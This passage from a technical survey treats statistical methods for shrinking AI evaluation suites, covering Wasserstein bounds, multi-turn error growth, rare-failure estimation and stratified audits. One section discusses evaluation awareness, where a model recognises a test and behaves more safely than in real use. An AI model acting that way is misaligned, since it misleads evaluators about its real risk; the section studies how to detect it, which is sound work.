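where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two models' parameters. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) combines this with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula. The average of any function with Lipschitz constant L then differs between the two distributions by at most ε · L · ‖θ − θ′‖. If ε is 0, every model gets the same inputs, as in a single-turn test.

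This condition is hard to apply to language models. Two models with different architectures have no meaningful parameter distance, and a small change in parameters can change an important reply. The evaluator would instead need a distance between the models' behaviour and evidence about how strongly users react to differences in behaviour. As the later review *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, the theory also assumes that the map is stateless, so using the same model again always produces the same distribution. Users who learn over several months what a chatbot is good at would violate this assumption. They may also bring harder questions to a better model, which would make the real-use distribution U depend on the model even for single-turn prompts.

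*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) combines the distribution map with Wasserstein balls, each centred on data that the model itself produced. To collect those data, an evaluator would have to run the new model in many conversations, which a reduced suite is supposed to avoid.

### How small differences grow over many turns

To keep the scenarios fixed, the evaluator can define each one as the starting point of a task, meaning the opening message, the files and the instructions for a simulated user. Everything that happens afterwards counts towards the model's loss on that starting point. The Wasserstein bound between the full and reduced suites then still holds, but L may be very large because a small difference at the start can grow with every turn.

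If each turn multiplies a difference by up to K, ten turns multiply it by up to K¹⁰, which is about 58 for K = 1.5. L can therefore be up to K¹⁰ times as large as it would be if the evaluator graded the starting point directly.

Simulated users add another error, because each of their messages differs a little from what a real user would have written. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the equivalent problem for a learned simulator of an environment. Suppose that in any given state, one step of the simulator is within a Wasserstein distance of Δ from one real step. After n steps, the total difference δ(n) has two sources. The difference from the previous steps has grown by a factor of up to K, and the latest step has added up to Δ:

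δ(n) ≤ K · δ(n − 1) + Δ.

Starting from δ(1) ≤ Δ and applying this repeatedly gives

δ(n) ≤ Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

The table shows the sum in brackets, which is the limit on the total difference as a multiple of the difference per turn.

| K | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 113 | 6,649 |

With K = 1.5, a difference of 0.01 per turn can grow to 1.13 after ten turns. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the final state, the bound on the difference in loss is also 1.13, which is useless because losses can't differ by more than 1.

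To apply the theorem to conversations, the evaluator has to treat the model's reply and the user's next message as a single step. K then depends on both. It could be below 1 if users repeat their goal whenever a conversation drifts, or if an agent tests its code and fixes mistakes. It could be well above 1 because one wrong command can send an agent down a very different path. Even in the simple grid world that Asadi and colleagues use as an example, K is 2, because a wall can stop one of two neighbouring robots while the other moves on. With K at 2, ten steps would allow a factor of 1,023.

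The theorem gives an upper limit, so real differences may be smaller. Asadi and colleagues show that the limit is exact for deterministic linear systems, so lowering it would require further assumptions. An evaluator could estimate the growth by running pairs of nearly identical tasks and measuring how far apart each pair is after each turn, but rare large divergences would be easy to miss.

### Nested distances

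The ordinary Wasserstein distance between whole conversations also ignores when information becomes available. Planners encountered this problem first, and the earlier example of the trader and the one-cent difference illustrates it.

Pflug and Pichler solve it with the nested distance in *A Distance for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Models*. The nested distance uses transport plans between whole sequences of events, but a plan may not use information about the future. At every stage, the plan must reproduce both processes' probabilities for what comes next, given what has happened so far. *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple formula for two stages. For each pair of first messages, the formula adds the distance between them to the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of what follows each one. The nested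 distance is the lowest average of this sum over all ways of pairing the first messages.

Suppose that in one set of conversations, every user opens with the same message, then half make a harmless request and half a dangerous one. The two requests are 2 apart. In a second set, the opening is shifted by 0.01 from that message, in one direction before a harmless request and in the opposite direction before a dangerous one. The ordinary distance between the sets is 0.01, because each conversation can be matched with one in the other set that has the same request and an opening 0.01 away. The nested distance is 1.01. The openings contribute 0.01, and the requests contribute half of 2, because after the opening either request is equally likely in the first set but only one is possible in the second. A model that has learned to recognize the shifted openings can prepare for the dangerous request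 in the second set but not in the first.

Pflug and Pichler prove that the optimal values of two multistage problems differ by at most L times the nested distance, and that this bound cannot be improved in general. An earlier result by Heitsch and Römisch, in *Stability and scenario trees for multistage stochastic programs*, uses an ordinary distance plus a separate term for the difference in information. That term depends on the nearly optimal decisions in both problems, so it is harder to use than a single distance.

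For evaluators, the nested distance becomes relevant when developers optimise a model against the suite, since the optimised model may exploit early clues that real conversations lack. But the theorem would require several changes before it applied:

- It assumes that decisions do not affect the scenarios. This is true of a user who follows a fixed script, but not of one who reacts to the replies.
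- The costs have to be convex in the decisions. There is no average of two text replies, so the decision would have to be a set of probabilities for different replies.
- The evaluator needs to know how likely each continuation is after each possible history, and ordinary logs do not contain this information.

More logs do not solve the last problem. Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Convergence of the Smoothed Empirical Process in Nested Distance*, give an example with two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A player sees the first and has to guess the second. The best guess is always 0.5, with an average error of 0.25. In a recorded sample, however, every first number occurs only once, so a player who has memorised the sample can guess the second number with no error, whether the sample has ten pairs or ten million. Recorded conversations have the same weakness if every opening message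 is unique.

The solution is to treat similar histories as the same. Pflug and Pichler blur the recorded paths with random noise, while Backhoff and colleagues round every observation to the centre of a small grid cell, so that several paths can share a history. If the probabilities of the next step change smoothly with the history, the nested distance then shrinks like n^(−1/(dT)) for n recorded paths with T stages of d ≥ 3 dimensions each. For ten messages of three dimensions each, the rate is n^(−1/30), so 10,000 conversations would reduce the distance to about 74% of its value for one conversation. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between whole conversations shrinks at the same rate, so the slowness comes from the number of turns rather than from accounting for the information available at each turn.

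Special cases are easier. Cabral and da Costa (2017), in *Nested distance for stagewise-independent processes*, prove that if each stage is independent of the earlier ones, the nested distance is the sum of the Wasserstein distances at each stage. This condition holds for a fixed quiz with randomly chosen questions, but not for an ordinary conversation. Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025), in *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones*, show that the rate can approach n^(−1/2) for distributions with very smooth densities. It is unclear whether embeddings of real messages are that smooth.

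An evaluator could also collect the missing information directly by restarting conversations from the same point. Three continuations at each of ten turns give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 endings for a single opening. She would need to reduce this tree, but the simple methods for single-turn suites are not enough. According to *Scenario Tree Reduction via Wasserstein Barycenters* (2024), calculating the nested distance between two given trees is relatively easy, but finding the smaller tree that minimises it is much harder.

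### Models that recognise a test

All these bounds assume that a model has the same loss on a prompt in a test as in real use. Evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell that it is being tested, can break this assumption. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests more often when they look like part of a safety test.

Write ℓ_test and ℓ_use for the model's losses in the two settings. Even if the suite contains exactly the prompts of real use with exactly the right weights, the error is

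Σᵢ pᵢ [ℓ_test(M, xᵢ) − ℓ_use(M, xᵢ)].

If the average loss is 0.02 in the test and 0.10 in use, the score is 0.08 too low, even though the Wasserstein distance between the suite and real use is zero. The total error therefore has a fourth term, which no distance between prompts can limit. If the model's behaviour changes on at most a share a of the prompts by weight, this term is at most a, because losses lie between 0 and 1. The evaluator would have to know a to use this bound.

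Sometimes the clue is in the prompt itself, such as an unusually tidy scenario or an obviously fictional company. The loss is then still a function of the prompt, but L is large because a small change in wording produces a large change in behaviour. If the clue is elsewhere, such as in the software environment or the system instructions, the prompts can be identical, and L does not capture the clue's effect.

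A reduced suite can reproduce the full suite's score exactly and still have this error, because the model may recognise both as tests. Comparing the two suites can't reveal the error. The evaluator would have to compare the model's results on the same prompts in the test and in real use, perhaps during a limited release. With 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and one graded attempt per prompt in each setting, the average difference would have a 95% margin of error of ±0.086, which is small enough to detect a large change in behaviour but not the difference of 0.08 in the example.

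## Rare and severe failures

An error of 0.01 in average loss hardly matters for a model with a risk of 0.30, but for a model with a risk of 0.002 it is five times the risk itself. Models with risks of 0.002 and 0.0002 differ by less than 0.002, yet over a million requests one fails about 2,000 times and the other about 200. If the failures are instructions for making a poison, the developer needs to know which of these models it has.

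### Twenty failures in 10,000 prompts

Suppose a suite has 10,000 equally weighted prompts, and a model always fails 20 of them and always passes the rest, so its risk is 0.002. If an evaluator keeps 100 prompts at random, each failing prompt has a 99% chance of being left out. She therefore misses all 20 about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and estimates a risk of 0. Each prompt she keeps has a weight of 1%, so the smallest nonzero estimate she can get is 0.01, which is five times the true risk.

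With about 98% probability, the subset contains at most one failing prompt, and the estimate is within 0.008 of the truth. That accuracy would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark, but here it isn't enough to tell whether the model ever fails. The evaluator would have to keep about 1,400 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 4,400 to bring the standard error down to a quarter of the risk.

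The Wasserstein bound is even more demanding. If a failing prompt and a passing one are a ground distance δ apart, L is at least 1/δ. The bound L · W can then be below 0.002 only if W is below 0.002δ, so prompts would have to move, on average, less than 1/500 of the distance between those two.

### Where the failures lie

Choosing the 100 prompts to minimise D(K) can work better or worse than a random draw, depending on where the failures lie. A typical kept prompt represents 100 prompts, or 1% of the suite. If keeping it shortens their moves by 0.1 on average, D(K) falls by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A failing prompt must lower D(K) by a similar amount to be selected.

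If the 20 failures form a tight cluster, such as variants of one trick for getting around a model's safety training, one kept prompt can represent them all. Keeping one lowers D(K) by about 0.002 times the cluster's distance from the nearest other kept prompt. At a distance of 1 the reduction is 0.002, so the best subset includes one failure, gives it a weight of 0.002 and estimates the risk exactly. At a distance of 0.3 the reduction is only 0.0006, so the best subset leaves the cluster out. The cluster's weight then goes to a passing prompt, and the estimated risk is 0.

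If each failing prompt instead lies at a distance of 1 from everything else, including the other failures, keeping it reduces the Wasserstein distance by only 0.0001, so the best subset leaves out all 20. Planners have the same problem. Zhuang, Cheng and Qi (2025) write in *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework* that methods that aim for statistical similarity often exclude extreme scenarios. The k-center method, which repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already chosen, would include all 20. Its estimate of the failure rate would be exactly 0.002 with redistributed weights, but a plain average would count 20 failures among 100 prompts and give 0.20, a hundred times too high.

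The failures may also be scattered among passing prompts with nearly the same embeddings, for example if the model fails only when a particular digit appears. A prompt's embedding then doesn't help predict whether the model will fail on it, so the selection does about as well as a random draw. It usually misses all 20 failures, and if it keeps one, that prompt takes on the weight of about 99 passing neighbours. A deterministic method also returns the same subset every time, so repeating the selection would not reveal the missed failures. Kjorvezir and colleagues found weak agreement between neighbouring prompts, which suggests that scattered failures are common.

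### Average loss in the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. In the example, the worst 1% of the suite is 100 prompts. The model fails 20 of them, so its CVaR is 0.20. The worst 0.1% is 10 prompts, and the model fails all of them, so its CVaR is 1. With τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary risk.

The result depends on whether a "case" is a prompt or a single response. Suppose another model fails every prompt 0.2% of the time. Its risk is also 0.002, and so is its CVaR over prompts for every τ, because no prompt is worse than any other. Over single responses, both models have a CVaR of 0.20 at the 1% level.

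CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a threshold t:

CVaR(M, P) = minimum over t of { t + (1/τ) · Σᵢ pᵢ max(ℓ(M, xᵢ) − t, 0) }

The best t is the value-at-risk, the loss at which the worst share begins. The formula leads to a bound in three steps:

1. For any t, cutting off the loss below t cannot make two prompts' losses differ by more than before. The function max(ℓ − t, 0) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and its average differs between the full and reduced suites by at most L · W(P, Q).
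2. Dividing by τ, the whole expression in curly brackets differs by at most L · W(P, Q)/τ, whatever t is.
3. If two functions of t never differ by more than some amount, their minimums don't either.

So

|CVaR(M, P) − CVaR(M, Q)| ≤ L · W(P, Q)/τ.

*A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) proves the corresponding inequality for two distributions of losses. For the worst 1% of losses, the bound on the error in CVaR is 100 times L · W, the bound for average loss. If L · W is 0.05, the CVaR bound is 5, which is useless because CVaR can't exceed 1.

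The error in CVaR can be as much as 100 times the error in average loss. If the reduced suite contains no failing prompts, the error in average loss is 0.002 and the error in CVaR is 0.20. If the reduced suite has 100 equally weighted prompts, the worst 1% is a single prompt, so the estimated CVaR is either 0 or 1 for a model that gets the same pass or fail result each time it runs a prompt.

A large random sample does better for one fixed model. Prashanth and Bhat show that the error in estimated CVaR shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The dimension of the prompts doesn't affect this rate because each loss is a single number, but the constant factor in the rate grows as the tail share gets smaller.

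### The chance of crossing a threshold

A developer may want to know the share of prompts on which the loss exceeds some limit, such as 0.5. No multiple of L · W can bound the error in this share. Suppose a model's loss is 0.499 on the 100 kept prompts and 0.501 on the 9,900 dropped ones. The average losses on the reduced and full suites differ by about 0.002, but the share above 0.5 is 0% on the reduced suite and 99% on the full one. Moving both losses closer to 0.5 makes L as small as desired without changing these shares.

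The evaluator can get a bound by choosing a margin δ and replacing the jump at t with a ramp that rises from 0 at a loss of t − δ to 1 at a loss of t. The ramp has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/δ. The share of the full suite with a loss of t or more is then at most the share of the reduced suite with a loss above t − δ, plus L · W/δ. If L · W is 0.01 and δ is 0.2, the extra term is 0.05, which is still 25 times the failure rate in the example.

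Planners have to deal with thresholds when they need a reservoir to stay between two levels with a given probability, or when a later decision is all or nothing. Henrion, Küchler and Römisch, in *Discrepancy distances and scenario reduction in two-stage stochastic integer programming*, replace the Wasserstein distance with a discrepancy:

α(P, Q) = maximum over the sets B in a chosen class of |P(B) − Q(B)|

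If the scenarios above the threshold form a set in the class, α directly limits the error in their probability.

The class of sets used to measure discrepancy has to suit the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the cost is 2ξ₁ if ξ₁ is no larger than either ξ₂ or 0.5, and 1 otherwise. All the scenarios lie on the line ξ₁ = ξ₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, and the average cost is 0.5. A tiny shift that makes ξ₁ larger than ξ₂ raises the cost to 1 in every scenario. The Wasserstein distance and the discrepancy over upright rectangles are both tiny for this shift, but the discrepancy over a class that includes sets with slanted sides is 1.

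A planner can work out the necessary shapes from the constraints, but an evaluator doesn't know what shape a model's failures form in embedding space. If she computes the discrepancy over every possible set, it equals the total weight of the dropped prompts, which is 0.99 in the example.

Discrepancies are also expensive to compute. The redistribution rule no longer gives the best weights, so the planner needs a linear program, with up to 2ᵐ pairs of constraints for m kept scenarios. Henrion and colleagues measured how long it took on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 to find the best weights for a given subset of 100 scenarios:

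| Dimensions | Directions the sets' sides can face | Time, 10 kept | Time, 20 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 s | 6 s |
| 3 | 9 | 7 s | 948 s |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 s | 17 s |
| 4 | 12 | 40 s | 3,509 s |

Choosing the subset takes longer still, because forward selection has to solve this problem for every candidate. Selecting 15 of 100 scenarios in four dimensions took 1,945 seconds even with upright boxes. In smaller tests, forward selection sometimes produced twice the smallest possible discrepancy. A faster approach in the paper spreads the kept points evenly with a quasi-random sequence and optimises the weights once, which cut the discrepancy by up to half.

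Even with the best weights, the subsets of 20 in the table had discrepancies of 0.31 to 0.39, which are far too large for estimating a failure rate of 0.2%. Prompt embeddings also have hundreds of dimensions, rather than the three or four in the table.

### Reductions that protect the tail

CVaR depends only on losses in the tail, so a planner who minimises it can ignore many scenarios. In *Scenario Reduction for Risk-Averse Stochastic Programs*, Arpón, Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli (2018) prove that when costs are convex in the decision, the planner can remove every scenario whose cost under the optimal decision is strictly below the value-at-risk without changing the optimal CVaR. She only has to rescale the remaining probabilities and enlarge the tail share. If she started with the worst 10% and removed 85% of the probability, the new tail share is 0.10/0.15, or about 67%.

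Applying the theorem exactly requires knowing the optimal decision, which is the solution being sought. Arpón and colleagues therefore solve a small version of the problem first. They estimate the resulting decision's loss in every scenario, discard the scenarios where the loss appears to be below the threshold, and reduce the rest with an ordinary distance.

The tests covered the worst 10% of costs in problems with 10,000 scenarios. In an energy investment problem, standard backward reduction to 300 scenarios gave an optimal value that was off by more than 15% in at least half of the runs, while the new method was very accurate. In an aircraft allocation problem, many scenarios had costs exactly equal to the value-at-risk and none had lower costs, so the theorem allowed no removals. The new method still beat the standard one, but by a smaller margin.

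Evaluators who compare models can't use this theorem, because a list of models has no convex structure. Suppose model A fails some chemistry prompts and model B fails some law prompts. If the evaluator keeps only the prompts in A's tail, B will pass every remaining prompt.

Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2015), in *Problem-driven scenario generation*, avoid this problem by keeping every scenario that is in the tail of at least one allowed decision, a set they call the risk region. Under mild conditions, merging all the other scenarios into one doesn't change CVaR for any allowed decision, as long as the merged scenario is also outside the region. Their sampling method draws scenarios at random, keeps those in the region and merges the others into their average. If 90% of the probability lies outside the region, 100 kept scenarios are equivalent to about 1,000 ordinary draws.

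The planner must be able to tell from a scenario alone whether it could ever be in the tail. For investment portfolios whose returns follow a normal or similar distribution, Fairbrother and colleagues derive the exact region containing such scenarios. For losses that always rise with demand, they derive a larger region that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. The saving shrinks as the number of uncertain quantities grows, because more scenarios are bad for some decision.

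An evaluator with a fixed list of source models could build the risk region from their existing scores. Keeping every prompt in any source model's tail and merging the rest preserves those models' CVaR exactly. But a new model may fail on prompts outside the region, and a region that allows for every possible model is the whole suite.

Another approach builds severity into the ground cost. As Arpón and colleagues describe, Pineda and Conejo (2010) fix a reference decision by solving the problem for the average scenario. Each scenario's excess is the amount by which its cost under this decision exceeds the value-at-risk, or zero if it doesn't. The ground cost between two scenarios is the difference between their excesses, so two scenarios outside the tail are at distance zero and can be merged freely. This method requires the cost of every scenario under the reference decision, and other decisions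 may have a different tail.

An evaluator can use severity without knowing which prompts a model fails. Let s(x) be the harm that a failure on prompt x would cause, and suppose that she wants the average of s(x) · ℓ(M, x). For a dropped prompt x and a kept prompt y, this harm differs by at most

s(x) · L · c(x, y) + |s(x) − s(y)|.

Using this expression as the ground cost gives a valid bound on the error in average harm. If a failure on each of the 20 isolated prompts would be 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, keeping such a prompt now reduces the transport cost by at least 100 times as much, which favors selecting it. The evaluator must know in advance which failures would be severe and still needs a value for L. The method favors only prompts that look dangerous, so it can miss an ordinary-looking prompt that triggers a dangerous response.

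### Forecasting from the worst queries

Researchers who estimate rare failures of language models mostly don't use a Lipschitz constant. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's probability of producing a harmful response, because a query that produces none in a single test can still have a small chance of doing so. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries.

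For example, suppose the top 1% of queries each produce the harmful response with probability at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% with probability at least 0.001. As the number of queries needed to reach the threshold p grows from 100 to 1,000, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If each further tenfold increase also multiplies −ln p by 0.75, it reaches 3.89 at 100,000 queries, and the worst of those queries would produce the harmful response about 2% of the time.

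When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts across all the sizes they tested were within a factor of ten, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the highest ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes less compute to calculate than the probability of any harmful response.

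Extrapolating to larger scales requires an assumption about the shape of the tail instead of the Lipschitz assumption. The highest probabilities must already follow the pattern that continues at larger scales. The test queries must also be random draws from the distribution the model will face in use. A subset chosen by clustering does not meet this condition, because its ten riskiest prompts are not the ten riskiest from a random sample.

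### Sampling from an unsafe version

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution where the event is common and then reweighting the samples. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability 0.0001, and that an altered version does so half the time. In 500 samples, the original model would produce 0.05 harmful answers on average and the altered one about 250. The evaluator weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This weight averages 0.0002 here, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001.

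Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near 0.0001. They first showed how much a single test misses, using 313 harmful requests:

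| Model | Harmful on the single most likely response | Harmful at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This method relies on the unsafe version producing every kind of harmful answer that the target gives. If it almost never produces one of them, a limited sample will probably miss that kind and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models' probabilities. The evaluator also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

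The method estimates the risk of one request at a time, and nearby requests can have very different risks. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An increase from 0.000001 to 0.0001 changes the loss by less than 0.0001, so it barely affects L, but it multiplies the expected number of harmful answers by a hundred. The Lipschitz condition can therefore hold with a small L and still give almost no information about rare harm.

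Importance sampling can also apply to prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), two of the four methods draw prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then reweight the results. The tests used outputs so rare that ordinary sampling with the same budget would produce less than one on average.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that estimates the probability of a rare event using only a model's responses. It splits the event into more common steps. If a tenth of prompts lead to responses of over 500 tokens, a tenth of those to over 2,000 and a tenth of those to over 8,000, the probability of exceeding 8,000 is 0.001. At each step, the method makes small changes to the prompts that passed the last threshold and keeps the changed versions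 that still pass it. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated the probability of extremely long responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

RareTrap works best if small changes to a severe prompt often give another severe prompt, so it still benefits from some smoothness. It also requires a severity score with intermediate levels, which response length provides but a pass/fail grade does not. The method uses another language model to convert random numbers into the tokens of each prompt, and the estimated probabilities vary substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

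## Adding randomly drawn prompts to get a valid error interval

The Wasserstein bound needs a value for L, and a plain random sample doesn't use the similarities between prompts. An evaluator can avoid both problems by using the ground cost to decide where to sample and then drawing the prompts at random. A poor embedding then widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid.

### One random prompt from each cluster

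Suppose the evaluator has divided the suite into m clusters, for example by assigning every prompt to its nearest kept prompt. Let W_k be the total weight of cluster k. Instead of running the kept prompts, she draws one prompt X_k at random from each cluster, picking xᵢ with probability pᵢ/W_k. Her estimate of the risk is

W₁ ℓ(M, X₁) + W₂ ℓ(M, X₂) + … + W_m ℓ(M, X_m).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible draws is the true risk on the full suite. The average of ℓ(M, X_k) is the sum of (pᵢ/W_k) ℓ(M, xᵢ) over the prompts in cluster k. Multiplying by W_k gives the sum of pᵢ ℓ(M, xᵢ), which is the cluster's contribution to the risk. The proof works for any clusters and any model, provided the developer finished the model before the draw.

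Because the draws are independent, their variances add up:

variance = W₁² σ₁² + W₂² σ₂² + … + W_m² σ_m²,

where σ_k² is the variance of the loss within cluster k. If the evaluator grades a single attempt at each prompt, σ_k² also includes the model's own randomness.

In the earlier example of five prompts on a line, drawing one prompt at random from each of the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {8, 10} gives a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for drawing two prompts independently from the whole suite. For the model that always failed the prompt at 2, the estimates from the cluster draws average to the true risk of 0.39, which the fixed subset missed by 0.20. But their standard error is 0.28, slightly more than the 0.26 for two independent draws from the whole suite.

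### Unequal clusters and unknown variances

If all clusters have the same weight, the variance is the average of the σ_k² divided by m. The variance of a simple random sample also includes the differences between the clusters' average losses. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same result for averages of training gradients.

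Drawing one prompt from each cluster can give a much larger standard error than a simple random sample if the clusters have unequal weights. Suppose one of 100 clusters has half of the suite's weight, and the loss has a variance of 0.09 both inside that cluster and across the whole suite. The one prompt drawn from that cluster contributes 0.5² × 0.09 = 0.0225 to the variance of the estimate, so the standard error is at least 0.15. A simple random sample of 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.03. Clusters from a Wasserstein reduction often have unequal weights because one kept prompt can represent thousands of near-duplicates.

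The evaluator can split large clusters or draw more prompts from them. If she draws from each cluster in proportion to its weight, the variance is never higher than for a simple random sample. Neyman allocation also draws more from clusters where the loss varies more, and it is the best choice if she knows the variances. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, estimates these variances from a 5% pilot sample in each capability area. But Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that Neyman allocation with poorly estimated variances could do worse than simple random sampling.

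Fogliato's group estimated the accuracy of image classifiers and found that the gains from clustering varied widely. Proportional draws from the clusters needed about a tenth as many labelled images as simple random sampling on one dataset, a fifth as many on another and just as many on a third. Clustering images by a model's predicted chance of success generally worked better than clustering them by their embeddings.

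Text embeddings may help even less with prompts. For pass/fail results, the variance within a group is half the probability that two random members have different results. In Kjorvezir and colleagues' GPQA data, pairs of nearest neighbours had the same result barely more often than pairs matched only on category and difficulty. If prompts in an embedding cluster agree no more often than those nearest neighbours, clustering by embedding lowers the within-group variance by about 1% compared with grouping by category and difficulty.

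To calculate a standard error, the evaluator needs two independent draws from each cluster, because a single draw doesn't show how much the loss varies there. If the two losses are a and b, then (a − b)²/2 is an unbiased estimate of σ_k², and the cluster adds W_k²(a − b)²/4 to the estimated variance of the final estimate. With a fixed budget, drawing two prompts per cluster halves the number of clusters she can use. With one draw per cluster she can still apply Hoeffding's inequality, but for 100 equal clusters it gives ±0.136, the same as for 100 prompts drawn without clustering.

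### Correcting a reduced suite with an audit

An evaluator may want to keep a fixed reduced suite, perhaps because she uses it to follow a model through training. She can then predict that each dropped prompt has the same loss as its nearest kept prompt. Under the redistribution rule, the average of these predictions over the whole suite is R(M, Q), the risk on the reduced suite. To correct it, she draws an audit at random from the dropped prompts, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and runs the model on those too. If w is the total weight of the dropped prompts, the corrected estimate is

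R(M, Q) + w × (average over the audit of the prompt's loss minus its nearest kept prompt's loss).

Averaged over all possible audits, the second term equals the amount by which R(M, Q) is too low, so the corrected estimate is unbiased. It remains unbiased even if the developer trained the model on the kept prompts, as long as the audit prompts are new to the developer. In that case, the losses on the kept prompts are near 0, and the audit adds back the missing risk.

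The audit's size depends on how often neighbours have different results. Suppose a model always passes or always fails each prompt, its risk is 0.10, and nearly all of the weight is on dropped prompts. A prompt's loss has a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so a plain random sample needs 900 prompts for a standard error of 0.01. The difference between a prompt's loss and its neighbour's is −1, 0 or 1, so the variance of that difference is at most the share of pairs that disagree. If 5% disagree, the audit needs at most 500 prompts, 44% fewer than the plain random sample, but it may need 1,200 if 12% disagree.

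The kept prompts also add runs. With 200 of them, the total at 5% disagreement is 700 runs, compared with 900 for a plain sample, and with 400 there is no saving. At a standard error of 0.02, a plain sample needs only 225 runs, while the correction needs 325, made up of 125 for the audit and 200 for the kept prompts. The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly when the evaluator needs high precision or would run the kept prompts anyway.

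The correction helps only when neighbours agree far more often than unrelated prompts do. In this example, two unrelated prompts would disagree 18% of the time, and neighbours must disagree less than 9% of the time. The variance of a pass/fail result is at most 0.25, so with the 36% to 42% disagreement in Kjorvezir's data, the correction would require an audit at least 40% larger than one that ignored the neighbours.

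### Control variates, prediction-powered inference and AIPW

A weak prediction can still help if the evaluator gives it less influence. In statistics, a control variate is a quantity with a known average that she can subtract from a noisy measurement to reduce its variance. Here it is the nearest kept prompt's loss, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the audit size for a standard error of 0.01 in the same example, assuming that the neighbours also fail 10% of the time:

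| Share of neighbours that disagree | Audit, full correction | Best multiplier | Audit, best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.72 | 431 |
| 9% | 900 | 0.50 | 675 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 0.33 | 800 |
| 18% | 1,800 | 0 | 900 |

With the right multiplier, the audit never needs more prompts than a plain sample. Estimating the multiplier from the audit itself adds a small bias, which shrinks as the audit grows. For the neighbours in Kjorvezir's data, the audit would need roughly 3% to 8% fewer prompts at best, before counting the kept prompts.

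*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes control variates as a forerunner of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines a few trusted grades with many predicted ones. Usually, people grade a small random sample of responses and a language model grades all of them. According to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a worse predictor widens the intervals but leaves them valid. They can, however, become wider than they would be without the predictions. In tests on two benchmarks, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that standard PPI did considerably worse than ignoring the model's grades, and that calibrating those grades improved PPI.

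AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) comes from research on causal inference and has the same structure. In the version Bowyer and colleagues tested, the evaluator runs the target model on a random subset and fits a regression that predicts its result on a prompt from the source models' results. She then subtracts the average prediction for the kept prompts from the average for the dropped prompts, multiplies the difference by the share of prompts dropped, and adds the result to the subset's average. Because the regression is fitted on the same prompts it helps correct, the estimate can be somewhat biased when the subset is small. Fitting the regression on one half of the subset and correcting with the other half avoids this bias.

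Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* that AIPW consistently beat a plain random average, even on models stronger than the source models. The gains were generally modest and depended on how similar the models were.

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) achieved larger gains by also changing which prompts they drew. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, predicts the target's chance of passing each prompt and updates the prediction after every answer. It is more likely to draw prompts whose results are uncertain. It then divides each prediction error by the prompt's probability of being drawn, so the error on a prompt twice as likely as usual to be drawn counts half as much. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are wrong.

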